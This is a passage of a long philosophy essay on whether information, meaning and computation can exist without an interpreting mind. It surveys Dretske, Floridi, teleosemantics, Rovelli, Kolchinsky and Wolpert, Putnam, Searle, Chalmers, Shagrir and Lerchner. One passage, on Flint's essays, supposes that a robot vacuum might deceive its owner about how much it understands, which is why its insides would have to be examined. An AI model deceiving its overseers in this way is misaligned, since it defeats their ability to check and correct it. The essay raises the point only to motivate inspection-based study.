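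Some causes don't fit Fodor's ingenious theory. A microelectrode in the right place could produce the brain state whether or not horses ever did, so that link doesn't depend on horses. The theory may also be circular. On his account, cows can produce a certain chemical event in the brain only because horses can. The natural explanation is that the event means "horse" and the animal mistakes the cow for one, but Fodor can't use this explanation, because the dependence is supposed to give the event its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory has won general agreement, and the recurring complaint is that each relies on meaning at some point.

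These failures show that reliable indication isn't enough for belief, but not that meaning must come from a mind. Dretske's explanation of knowledge is incomplete without an account of what else belief requires.

### Floridi: truth and explanation

Floridi starts with data that are already meaningful, so he doesn't have to explain how meaning arises from correlation. Like Dretske, he requires information to be true. In *The Philosophy of Information* (2010), he gives the example of a shopper who asks when the supermarket opens, is told the wrong time, and can complain of having received no information at all.

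Scarantino and Piccinini, in *Information Without Truth*, object that the main notions of information in cognitive science and computer science allow a system to have information that something is so when it isn't. Floridi doesn't mind this usage, which he compares to supermarkets shelving tomatoes with the vegetables, but he maintains that semantic information in the strict sense is true. *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* (2019) offers a reasonable compromise, in which something can be information without being true but must be true to be informative. Much of this dispute is about a word, but a shopper with the wrong opening time sets out for the shop just as one with the right time would, and psychologists need some term for what guides them both.

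Floridi's more distinctive claim, in *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (2010), is that true information isn't yet knowledge. He imagines an Oracle who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a magic coin that always lands on the right answer. A Scribe, who has every reason to rely on the Oracle, records each question and its answer on a scroll. Floridi says that the Scribe is informed that Germany is in Europe but doesn't know it, because each answer comes from a separate toss and so no entry helps explain another.

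The Scribe has no answer to the question "how come?" If the information is that the water in the kettle is boiling, the answer might be that Mary wants tea, that she filled the kettle and switched it on, or that current is heating the element and the steam hasn't yet tripped the switch. Floridi models such explanations as a network. Explaining the information takes a certain number of yes-or-no answers, say ten, which flow from a source through witnesses, documents or experiments, each with a limited capacity. By a theorem about such networks, the greatest possible flow equals the capacity of the narrowest cut between the source and the target, so ten answers can't get through if the witnesses can together pass on only six. When all the required answers arrive and are correct, the network accounts for the information. A person then knows that something is so if it is true semantic information,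 a network accounts for it, and the person is informed both that it is so and that the network accounts for it.

Floridi and Dretske differ most clearly over a watch that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Both deny that someone who looks at it knows the time. Dretske's reason is that the watch carries no information about the time. Floridi thinks the person is informed of the time by luck, and lacks only the account needed for knowledge.

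Tommaso Piazza objected that people seem to know many things just from seeing them or being told them, without having an explanation. Floridi (2014), in *Perception and Testimony as Data Providers*, answers that perception and testimony supply data but don't amount to knowledge by themselves. If Alice sees a yellow light flashing on her dishwasher but can't answer any questions about why it is flashing, Floridi says, she is no better off than an Arduino, a simple circuit board that can read sensors.

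Most people would side with Piazza here, and so would Dretske, whose wine drinker only needs to look at the bottle. Floridi's treatment of animals makes his position harder to defend. He allows that a dog can know that the neighbour's cat is nasty, because we can credit the dog with an implicit account, such as a memory of past encounters. But a circuit board can also store a log of past events. Floridi treats them differently because he thinks the dog has some understanding and the board has none, but the network of questions and answers doesn't explain what that understanding is.

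## What would make information mean something to a physical system?

A circuit board with a log of readings and a dog that remembers the neighbour's cat both contain traces of past events. If only the dog knows anything, some physical difference between them ought to explain why. Flint (2021), in the essay series *The accumulation of knowledge*, turns this idea into a test. Suppose someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. How could we check the claim from the physics alone, without being told which parts were computers, maps or agents?

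Flint had a practical reason for asking. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it had developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. The owner couldn't safely find out by questioning the machine, because it might deceive them, so the test has to examine its insides.

### Four attempts at a physical test

Flint considers four definitions of knowledge and finds a counterexample to each. Under the simplest, a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings. A chart of a coastline looks like the coast, but a computer can store the same chart as a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like the coast.

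Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the computer stores the chart. Flint imagines a shipping container in which a computer with a camera finds an object and records its location. We could set up the container many times with the object in different places, and each time compare the object's position with the computer's final state. Their mutual information would have grown, and we could measure this without knowing that it was a computer.

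But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case. Each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond, so the case gradually gains mutual information about the object too. Few people would say the case knows where the object is.

The traces in the case are mixed with the effects of heat and stray light. If those effects vary at random from one run to the next, the case may carry very little information about the object, much as encrypted data carries none about the message for someone without the key. That could explain why the case doesn't know about the object, but it wouldn't explain why photographic film doesn't seem to know anything either, since a sheet of film in the case would record the object clearly.

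A commenter on Flint's *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021) accepted that a rock, considered in all its subatomic detail, knows about everything that has left a trace in it. Another commenter on the series suggested starting with mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge, then singling out the part that helps an object pursue a goal. Flint liked the simplicity of this but pointed out that we would then have to define a goal.

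The third definition considers only what Flint calls a digital abstraction layer: the coarse states of a machine, such as the zeros and ones in its memory, which change predictably whatever the individual atoms are doing. It excludes the case and the rock. But by this definition, a video camera that records all day would gain far more knowledge than a person in the same room, although the person can do much more with what they have seen. Rohin Shah gives this counterexample in a summary, endorsed by Flint, of the series.

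The fourth definition, from Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), is based on how knowledge affects action. As a system gains knowledge, its success depends more on the world being a certain way. For example, suppose a computer has only enough power to send one message to a satellite. As it gathers observations and narrows down the satellite's position, its success depends more and more on the satellite being where it has estimated.

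Flint tests for this commitment with go-karts. A computer-driven kart has planned its path through a right-hand bend. Just as it enters, we freeze the world and swap in a left-hand bend. The kart will handle the new bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, and the size of the difference measures how much it had learned about the course. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself, does equally well with or without the swap. Adding a hard drive that records everything the crude kart's sensors detect doesn't change this result, so unused recordings don't count as knowledge under this test.

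The counterexample is a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anybody uses the chart. No action ever depended on the chart, but Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that knowledge was accumulating on board. One could reply that the go-kart test already involves hypothetical events, so it could also include one in which somebody recovers the chart and uses it. But then we have to decide which hypothetical recoveries to allow, because with a good enough laboratory, somebody could also use the traces left in the computer's case.

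In a comment on Flint's essay, Charlie Steiner suggests that we count the chart as knowledge because we expect people to be able to read charts. To tell from the chart's atoms that it is knowledge, we would have to model the possible readers around it. If that is right, the chart's status depends on interpreters, even if none of them ever sees it.

### A history of use

The go-kart test shows that a system relies on some of its information, but not what any particular state means or when it is wrong. Teleosemantics is an attempt to explain both in terms of how the system came to rely on the state. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed leading versions. Rama (2024) explains in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* that most versions take a trait's function to be whatever natural selection favoured it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only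 the pumping helped its owner's ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it.

The standard example of a state with such a function is the one in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap at small dark specks moving across its field of view. Snapping at these specks fed the frog's ancestors because the specks were usually flies. According to teleosemantics, the state therefore means that a fly is there. If an experimenter rolls a small pellet past and the frog snaps at it, the state is false.

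This accounts for error, which Dretske's 1981 definition couldn't do by itself. It also replaces the teacher in his story about the child and the birds with natural selection. The teacher had to know what a bird was, but natural selection requires no knowledge. A state can even be wrong most of the time on this account. A small animal that bolts at every rustle is usually fleeing from the wind, but its alarm can still mean that a predator is near, because the few times a predator was there explain why the habit survived.

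It is less clear that the frog's state means "fly", rather than "food" or "small dark moving thing". In the ponds where frogs evolved, a frog that snapped at one of these was snapping at all three. Millikan argues that the state means food, because the parts of the frog that use it helped the frog's ancestors only when the speck was food. On her account, the frog is mistaken about the pellet. Neander argues that the state means something small, dark and moving, because that is what the visual system was selected to respond to. The pellet fits that description, so on her account the frog has seen it correctly, even though it isn't food.

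Two of the theory's main proponents disagree about whether its best-known example of error is an error at all, which is awkward for the theory. But the disagreement may come from trying to translate the frog's state into English. Perhaps the state's meaning is precise enough to be false of an empty patch of water, but not precise enough to be about flies rather than food. It would then be less precise than the meaning of a sentence, but it still wouldn't need an interpreter.

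Learning can supply functions too. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that an internal state gets the function of indicating something when learning gives the state control over a movement because it indicates that thing. Suppose a young bird eats an orange butterfly that makes it sick. Afterwards, the brain state that such butterflies produce makes the bird turn away. If a harmless species with the same colouring produces the state, the bird is mistaken. Nausea trains the bird, so it doesn't need a teacher who has a concept of poisonous butterflies.

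Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows for several such histories. Natural selection, learning and an organism's own survival can each explain why a system keeps producing a certain outcome. The system's states get their meaning from the relations to the world, such as correlations, that explain how it produces that outcome.

All of these accounts make meaning depend on the past, which leads to an odd result in a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman would have thoughts or mean anything by its words, since it had never encountered the things the words are for. Selection-based teleosemantics implies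 the same, but on the grounds that selection never favoured any of Swampman's parts for anything. This reasoning also implies that Swampman's heart has no function.

Many people find this hard to believe, because Swampman would avoid traffic just as well as Davidson did. Defenders of teleosemantics often reply that intuitions about such an improbable accident shouldn't decide a theory of how real animals work. On Shea's account, Swampman could begin to acquire meanings once learning and survival gave its behaviour a history. That makes the result less odd, although Swampman's first few moments remain a problem.

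Rama raises a more ordinary version of the difficulty. A theory of meaning should explain which properties a frog has now that a stone lacks, and what is different about a frog that makes a mistake. The selection of past frogs explains how the frog population changed, but it doesn't explain the mechanism in this frog, just as it doesn't explain how a frog develops from an egg. A defender of the historical account can answer that history determines what the frog's state means and physiology explains how it works. But then explaining why the frog represents anything requires an account of its present workings as well as its history.

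### Correlation plus survival

Carlo Rovelli's *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (2016) explains meaning through how a system works now, together with evolution. It starts from mutual information, which exists wherever physics rules out some combinations of two things' states. For example, the two ends of a compass needle can't both be north poles or both south poles, so each end carries 1 bit of information about the other.

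Correlations like this are everywhere, so Rovelli doesn't think they amount to meaning. He adds the condition that the correlation affects whether something stays alive. Imagine a bacterium with an internal state that makes it swim either left or right, and food that lies on one side or the other. Let P be the probability that the bacterium dies when its state is correlated with the food's position, and P′ the probability that it dies when we erase the correlation, so that it swims left and right as often as before but regardless of where the food is. The significance of the information is

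M = P′ − P

If one in ten bacteria would starve with the correlation and five in ten without it, M is 0.4. When M isn't zero, Rovelli calls the information directly meaningful. Where food is abundant, M falls to zero, but he still counts the information as indirectly meaningful, since the same ability could save the bacterium in a shortage. He takes a similar view of reading a newspaper, which probably won't save anyone's life today but can help people get other information that matters.

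The definition includes a simple notion of truth. The state that makes the bacterium swim to the right means that the food is on the right, and the state is false if the food is on the left. Rovelli presents this as the first link in a chain that would have to run through brains, language and society to reach human meaning. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he adds that sugar matters to a bacterium and a restaurant matters to a person for reasons that differ but have a common basis.

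Krzanowski, in a comment on the 2016 paper, points out consequences of the model that Rovelli didn't spell out. Anyone who thinks that only a cognitive agent can create meaning could also object that Rovelli uses the word too broadly. The two sides could partly settle this by calling Rovelli's quantity "usefulness", but they would still disagree about whether a long enough series of physical steps leads from usefulness to meaning. Rovelli doesn't describe the later steps, and appealing to a cognitive agent doesn't either, because it leaves open what makes the agent's own states about anything.

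Rovelli raises a doubt about his own definition because it relies on correlation, which depends on what could happen as well as what does. Two red balls side by side are correlated only if each could have been another colour and the two would always match. Physics routinely uses such possibilities, so Rovelli considers the definition properly physical. But he allows that we may be imposing these possibilities on nature, in which case an observer would be part of the definition.

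### How much of the information matters?

Rovelli took his model from Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who published a fuller theory two years later in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018). They want a definition of semantic information that applies to any physical system, whatever its history, including a newly made synthetic organism and presumably Swampman. They divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a viability function, which measures how well the system keeps itself in existence. They then compare how the system fares over some period with how it would have fared if its correlations with the environment had been scrambled at the start.

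They give three informal examples:

- Swap rocks between different fields, and after a year they will have crumbled no more than they would have anyway.
- Move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean, and after an hour they will be in much the same condition as if they had stayed.
- Move birds that have hidden food for later into other parts of the forest, and over the next year more of them will die, because they can't find what they hid.

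Only the birds lose much. A hurricane sustains itself on energy from warm water, but it doesn't need to match the details of a particular place.

Scrambling all the information shows whether it matters to the system, but not how much of it does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling, which makes the system unable to distinguish certain states of its environment. They define the amount of semantic information as the least mutual information the system can keep without any change in its viability.

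Suppose that a bird has hidden its food on the left or the right of a clearing, and that the nearest tree is an oak or a pine. All four combinations are equally likely, and the bird remembers both facts correctly, so it has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about the clearing. It has time to search only one side before winter. If it finds the food, it has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it doesn't, it starves. We can measure viability by the probability of survival:

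| What the bird's memory still matches | Information left | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Side and tree | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| Side only | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Tree only | 1 bit | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 bits | 0.4 |

A bird whose memory of the side is random searches the right place half the time, so its chances fall to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Scrambling its memory of the tree doesn't change its chances. The bird needs only 1 bit to keep its chances at 0.8, so one of its two bits is semantic.

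Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate a less obvious case. Food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and a simulated agent starts in the middle place knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places. It therefore needs to distinguish only "far left", "middle" and "far right", which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Shannon's formula gives about 1.37 bits for these, so roughly 60% of the agent's stored information is semantic.

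The benefit of such information can far exceed the energy needed to acquire it. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places and there is time to look in only one, someone who doesn't know where it is will miss out on half a million joules on average. Acquiring the bit that identifies the right place could take as little as kT ln 2 of energy, the same tiny amount as Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. The million joules come from the hamburger, not from the bit.

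### Is there room for error?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the semantic content of a system's state. It is the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after we scramble the information that doesn't affect the system's survival. If our bird remembers "left, oak", the content is that the food is certainly on the left and the tree is equally likely to be an oak or a pine.

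Misrepresentation is harder to explain in this way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information lowers its viability. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims away from it. But the mutant's internal state seems to track the food well, and the fault lies in its response. In most mistakes, by contrast, a generally useful state is wrong on one occasion.

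Suppose the bird remembers the side correctly only nine times in ten. Then the content of "left" is that the food is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. This content isn't false when the food is on the right, because it includes that possibility. This is a probabilistic version of the disjunction problem.

The theory has a measure for single cases that comes closer. It compares how probable a state of the environment is, given the memory, with how probable it was anyway. When the bird remembers "left" and the food is on the right, the result is log₂ (0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.3 bits, which is negative because the memory makes the food's actual location less probable. This may be the best way to define error within the theory, but it only shows that the memory is misleading, and calling the memory false takes a further argument.

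### Simulated foragers and proposed experiments

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed through a square world with about a thousand scattered pieces of food, burning fuel as it goes. It can detect food up to four units away, and when it does, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction. It collects any food that comes within one unit. Each piece refills a tenth of its tank, and it dies when the tank is empty.

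Here viability is the forager's expected lifetime. The researchers scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor, so that the forager set off at a random angle within a set range around the direction of the food. If η is the fraction of the circle that this range covers, the sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits each time the forager detects food. The researchers tried 200 noise levels and simulated 10,000 foragers at each.

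At low levels of noise, the foragers lived almost as long as with a perfect sensor. Beyond a certain level their lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues call the boundary the semantic threshold, and derive it from the geometry. A forager that aims slightly off still collects its target if it passes within the collecting distance r. For food at the edge of the sensor's range R, the largest safe noise level is

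η = (1/π) arcsin (r/R)

With r = 1 and R = 4, this is about 0.08, which allows an error of 14.5 degrees to either side and corresponds to about 3.6 bits. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits, since an exact direction takes infinitely many digits to specify, but nearly all of them would be wasted. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed or had it wander at random between meals.

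The plateau isn't quite flat, however. A forager that aims a few degrees off travels slightly farther to reach its food, so every bit of precision lengthens its life slightly. The original definition allows no loss of viability, so all of these bits would be semantic. To get the answer of 3.6, the researcher has to make another choice, though a sensible one, to ignore very small losses.

The simulation shows that scientists can apply the theory's calculations to a fairly realistic model. It doesn't test whether the information means anything to the forager, because the researchers had already defined meaning by the information's effect on survival. Some later applications have been looser. In Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank's *Exo-Daisy World* (2024), the system is a population of black and white daisies that regulates an imaginary planet's temperature by reflecting more or less light. Calculating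 every possible scrambling would have taken too much computation, so they left out that step and reported only correlations, without showing which of them the daisies need.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, propose laboratory experiments. In one, self-copying molecules would grow in a flow reactor under light that alternates between weak and strong, with different molecules doing better in each. If the mixture retained some trace of recent conditions, it could be better prepared for the next ones and produce more copies. In another, electrodes would apply an increasingly complex voltage to a chemical garden, a structure of mineral growths, to test whether its internal changes became more complex too. They also suggest experiments with synthetic cells and artificial particles that can respond to their surroundings. Such experiments could show whether something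 far simpler than a bacterium uses information to keep itself going. If it does, that use of information would be hard to explain by an interpreting mind.

### Who decides what counts as surviving?

The result of a scrambling test depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the system, how long the test lasts and what counts as viability. The bird's memory of its food, for example, matters little to its survival over the next hour but a great deal over the winter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the viability function comes from the scientist, not from the system. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe it as a product of the system's own dynamics. For now, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's description seems more accurate, since the forager study measured viability by expected lifetime and the daisy study measured it by the area the daisies covered.

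Once we have chosen the boundary, the period and the measure of viability, physics determines how much worse off the bird is without its memory. Meaning is then like a train's speed, which depends on the choice of reference frame but not on anyone's opinion, and unlike a banknote's value, which is observer-relative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that one could search for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information, and so use the dynamics to identify the agents.

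The choice of viability measure is harder to defend this way, because the measure is supposed to express what matters to the system itself. The theory's standard measure is low entropy, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit has drawbacks. For example, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could score well without remaining the same kind of thing. By this measure, freezing a bird solid would hardly count as harming it. Survival is a better measure for a bird, but we choose it because we already think the bird has an interest in staying alive. We don't think this of a rock, though it also lasts a long time.

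Even if we accept survival as the measure, it may not determine what a state means. Suppose people in one village avoid a certain red berry because they believe it is poisonous, and people in another avoid it because they believe it is cursed. The berry is poisonous, not cursed. Both beliefs are correlated with the same berries and save the same number of lives, and scrambling either one would do the same damage. A scrambling test would therefore assign them the same semantic information, although only the first is true. Rovelli could say that the difference arises later in the chain, from how each belief combines with others. For instance, the villagers who believe in the curse might think a priest can lift it, and eat the berries after a ceremony. But then a belief's meaning depends on its place in a larger system of thought, and survival value at most begins to explain it.

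## Does a machine compute anything unless someone interprets it?

If a belief's meaning depends on how it combines with other beliefs, a physical account of belief has to explain how physical states can combine in orderly ways. Computers seem to show that they can. A calculator gets from "7 + 5" to "12" by moving electric charge, and no step requires anyone to understand numbers. Many cognitive scientists think that brains compute too. But computation helps to explain interpretation only if the calculator would still be adding with nobody to interpret it, and some philosophers deny that it would.

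Mathematicians define a computation abstractly, as a set of states with a rule for which state follows which. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the simplest account of this relation to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. This account requires only a mapping f from physical states to abstract ones that preserves the order of the steps. If the computation goes from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state that f maps to A, it must go on to one that f maps to B. Many physical states can map to the same abstract state. In a memory chip, for example, every voltage near 5 volts might count as a 1.

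### The rock and the wall

This account lets us choose any mapping, so an ordinary object can count as going through the states of a machine, as Putnam showed in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose we divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages, s₁ to s₇. Putnam assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because the radiation and gravity that reach it keep changing, so no two stages have a state in common. A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, in the sequence ABABABA. If we let A stand for "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", then the rock has also gone through ABABABA.

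The same method works for any other sequence, so the rock implements every finite machine that runs without input. Putnam had done more than almost anyone to establish functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right computational organization, but he used this result to argue against it. If functionalism is true and the rock implements all these machines, the rock has a mind.

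Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and repeated it in a 1992 book. The wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time, so under some description the wall is running WordStar.

Searle saw this as a symptom of a deeper problem. We class something as a carburettor because of its physical effects, so a carburettor can't be made out of pigeons. But we class something as a computer because we can assign 0s and 1s to its states, and a computer scientist had seriously suggested that one could be made out of trained pigeons. Searle concluded that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass, and exist only for someone who assigns them to physical states. This goes further than his Chinese room argument, in which he accepted that a computer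 processes symbols and denied only that it understands them.

Searle claimed that a wall runs every program, and that nothing runs any program except relative to an interpreter. These claims need separate answers. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation could probably rule out the first, but thought it would not affect the second.

### What the rock would have done

A broken calculator that always displays 4 gives the right answer to 2 + 2, but it isn't adding, because it would also display 4 for 3 + 5. David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, finds the same fault in Putnam's rock. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock would have entered some other state, and Putnam's construction gives no reason to count that state as B. The abstract machine may also have states that didn't come up on this run, such as a C that leads to D, and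 nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam matched the rock to only one run of the machine, but an implementation also has to match what the machine would do in circumstances that never arise.

Chalmers then partly repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which is any part that stays wherever someone sets it. We map the clock's states to A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and to C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Then, even if the dial stays at 1, it is true that if the rock were in state C, it would go on to state D. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every machine that takes no input, and most physical systems probably contain both.

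Chalmers takes this to show that machines without input are too simple to matter. Each of their states has only one possible successor, so they can't respond to anything. Machines with inputs are harder to fake, but a system that records all its inputs and gives the right outputs can still do it. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and a record of inputs to the first device, it satisfies the definition of performing the second device's computation.

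To exclude this, Chalmers requires the parts to match as well. He treats the abstract machine's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the machine's rules specify. A fake can now succeed only if every part keeps a record of every other part. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times their original length, which is too long for any wall to hold.

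Chalmers admits that an impossibly large fake would still satisfy the definition, and that its demand for separate regions may exclude some real computers, which move their data around in memory. But the definition does answer the claim that walls run every program. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker result, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as a machine running a given program. This result matters for consciousness, because it would be strange if what a person feels now depended on idle parts of the brain. It matters less for computation, because whether a calculator adds depends on what it would display for other sums, much as whether a glass is fragile depends on what would happen if someone dropped it.

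On Chalmers's definition, everything still computes something. A rock, for instance, implements a machine with a single state by remaining a rock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter test that Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024. Suppose we label a rock's temperature 0, 1, 0, 1 as it rises degree by degree in the sun. Someone who knows the exact temperature can tell which of the 0s the rock has reached, but someone who knows only the label can't. The rock therefore fails the test, which requires every physical state that counts as 0 to reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the 0 itself does.

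### AND or OR?

Searle's other claim is harder to answer, because it applies to devices that everyone agrees are parts of computers. Consider a gate with two inputs that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use it to argue that computation depends on an observer. The table shows what it does, with the voltages translated in two ways:

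| Voltages in and out | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If low is 1 and high is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the right-hand column, the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both columns cover every possible input, so we can't choose between them using Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened with other inputs.

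In this case, though, the difference is small. Suppose the inputs come from sensors on two doors, and each sensor's voltage is high when its door is shut. If 1 means "shut", a guard can tell from the gate's output whether both doors are shut. If 1 means "open", the guard can tell whether at least one is open. These are the same two possibilities under different names, since at least one door is open exactly when they aren't both shut.

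Some circuits keep their function when we swap which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0. Given high, high, low, a circuit that adds three binary digits outputs the two digits high, low. If high is 1, this means 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, which is binary for two. If low is 1, it means 0 + 0 + 1 = 01, which is binary for one. Both sums are correct, and the circuit is an adder on either reading.

Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a device for which the choice matters more. The device has three voltage levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle for any other combination. If only voltages above 5 count as 1, the device computes AND. If everything above 2.5 counts as 1, it computes OR. A voltage of 3 is grouped with the low voltages on the first reading and with the high ones on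 the second, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 won't turn one reading into the other.

We can connect this device to the doors too, so that high means shut, middle means ajar and low means wide open. The guard wants to know whether both doors are shut, and for that purpose the device computes AND. A heating engineer wants to know whether the wind can blow straight through the building, which requires both doors to be wide open. For the engineer, a 1 means a door isn't wide open, so the device computes OR.

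Shagrir also shows how to build large circuits of this kind. One chain of four devices performs AND four times in a row on one reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that fewer consistent readings remain as a circuit grows, but swapping 0 and 1 throughout is always possible.

### Two ways to choose a function

Piccinini tries to settle such cases without using meaning. On his mechanistic view, a digital computer is a mechanism whose function is to process digits according to a rule, and digits are kinds of states that the mechanism itself responds to differently. In the two-level gate, "high" and "low" are the digits and the table of voltages is the rule, so "0" and "1" are only names. For the three-level device, Piccinini would look at its immediate surroundings, such as a keyboard and screen in a computer, or sense receptors and muscle fibres in an animal.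 If its output runs to a lock that responds only to more than 5 volts, the threshold that matters is 5 volts, and the device computes AND.

Shagrir replies that this moves the problem without solving it. Suppose the output runs to a robot arm that stays still at low voltage, moves slowly at middle voltage and moves fast at high voltage. We can group slow movement with fast movement or with staying still, so we again have two readings. Piccinini's answer works when the surroundings respond differently to only two voltage levels, but sometimes they respond differently to more.

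Shagrir (2022) argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that what a device's states represent determines which function it computes. On his account, a physical system computes only if some of its states represent things and its inputs and outputs mirror a relation between those things. The guard's device computes AND because its voltages represent doors as shut or not shut, while the engineer's identical device computes OR because its voltages represent something else. Stomachs and hurricanes don't compute because they don't represent anything.

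On this view, computation depends on meaning, so it requires an interpreter only if meaning does. Teleosemantics claims that natural selection can give meaning to a state in a frog's visual system. If so, the frog's brain could compute with that state even though nobody interprets it. But if a system computes only because its states already mean something, we can't explain their meaning by saying that the system computes.

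The three-level device may also compute more than one function. Its response to voltages makes it true that it computes AND with one threshold, OR with another, and a three-valued function if we keep all three levels apart. Chalmers accepts that computation is observer-relative in the weak sense that an observer can choose which of several true descriptions to use. Similarly, if someone is walking east and towards the station, we can choose which to mention, but our choice doesn't change the direction they are walking.

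### From voltages to consciousness

Lerchner draws a much larger conclusion from the same facts. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper, which appeared on PhilArchive in March 2026, gives the author's own view and not the company's. Its target is computational functionalism, here the claim that the right computation would produce consciousness on any hardware. The argument has five steps:

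1. Circuits settle into stable states, such as 5 volts. Lerchner calls this discretization, and it is ordinary physics that needs no observer.
2. Treating a stable state as a symbol from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1, is something else, which Lerchner calls alphabetization. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but the computation ignores it, because someone has decided that both voltages count as the same symbol.
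3. Physics doesn't favour any particular alphabet. The same sequence of voltages could be a melody, the melody backwards or a stream of market prices.
4. Whoever assigns the symbols must already have concepts for them to stand for, and concepts come from experience. People get the concept of red by picking out what many experiences of red have in common. A program that sorts pictures into clusters has only a statistical grouping.
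5. Computation therefore requires a conscious "mapmaker". Consciousness comes first, then concepts, then computation, so computation can't be what produces consciousness.

Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of and how that works, never because of its program.

Lerchner extends the argument to information, holding that a system processes information only if there is a finite alphabet of symbols, each with a probability, and that only a cognitive agent can supply the alphabet. Information would then also depend on such an agent, and a tree's rings would carry none until someone decided what to count.

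But information theory doesn't require a finite alphabet. Shannon's 1948 paper also covers signals that vary continuously. Suppose that a sensor's voltage follows the temperature of a room, with some random noise added, and that the signal and the noise both follow the usual bell curve. If the signal's variance is S and the noise's is N, the mutual information between temperature and voltage is

½ log₂ (1 + S/N)

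With S three times as large as N, this is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit per reading. The calculation doesn't require dividing the voltage into symbols, and the answer is the same in volts and millivolts. We still have to choose which two quantities to compare and over what range of conditions, but that is true of any measurement. Lerchner's point holds for messages in a code but not for physical correlation.

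The melody example is also weaker than it looks, because it considers only a single sequence of voltages. A device that replays a recorded tune and one that works out each note from the notes before it might go through exactly the same voltages on one run. But if we forced one note to a different value, the first device would carry on with its recording, while the second would continue differently. So the two are running different processes, whatever anyone takes the voltages to stand for. Such tests can't determine whether the voltages represent notes or prices if both would follow the same rules, but we don't need to know what the voltages represent to establish which process is running.

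### What an observer can get wrong

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, published three months after Lerchner's paper, make this kind of reply systematic. They grant that labels depend on an observer, but deny that a system's causal organization does. They think that Lerchner's argument runs together three tasks that someone faces in identifying a computation:

- Choosing labels, such as whether high voltage is 0 or 1. This is arbitrary, and makes no difference to any prediction.
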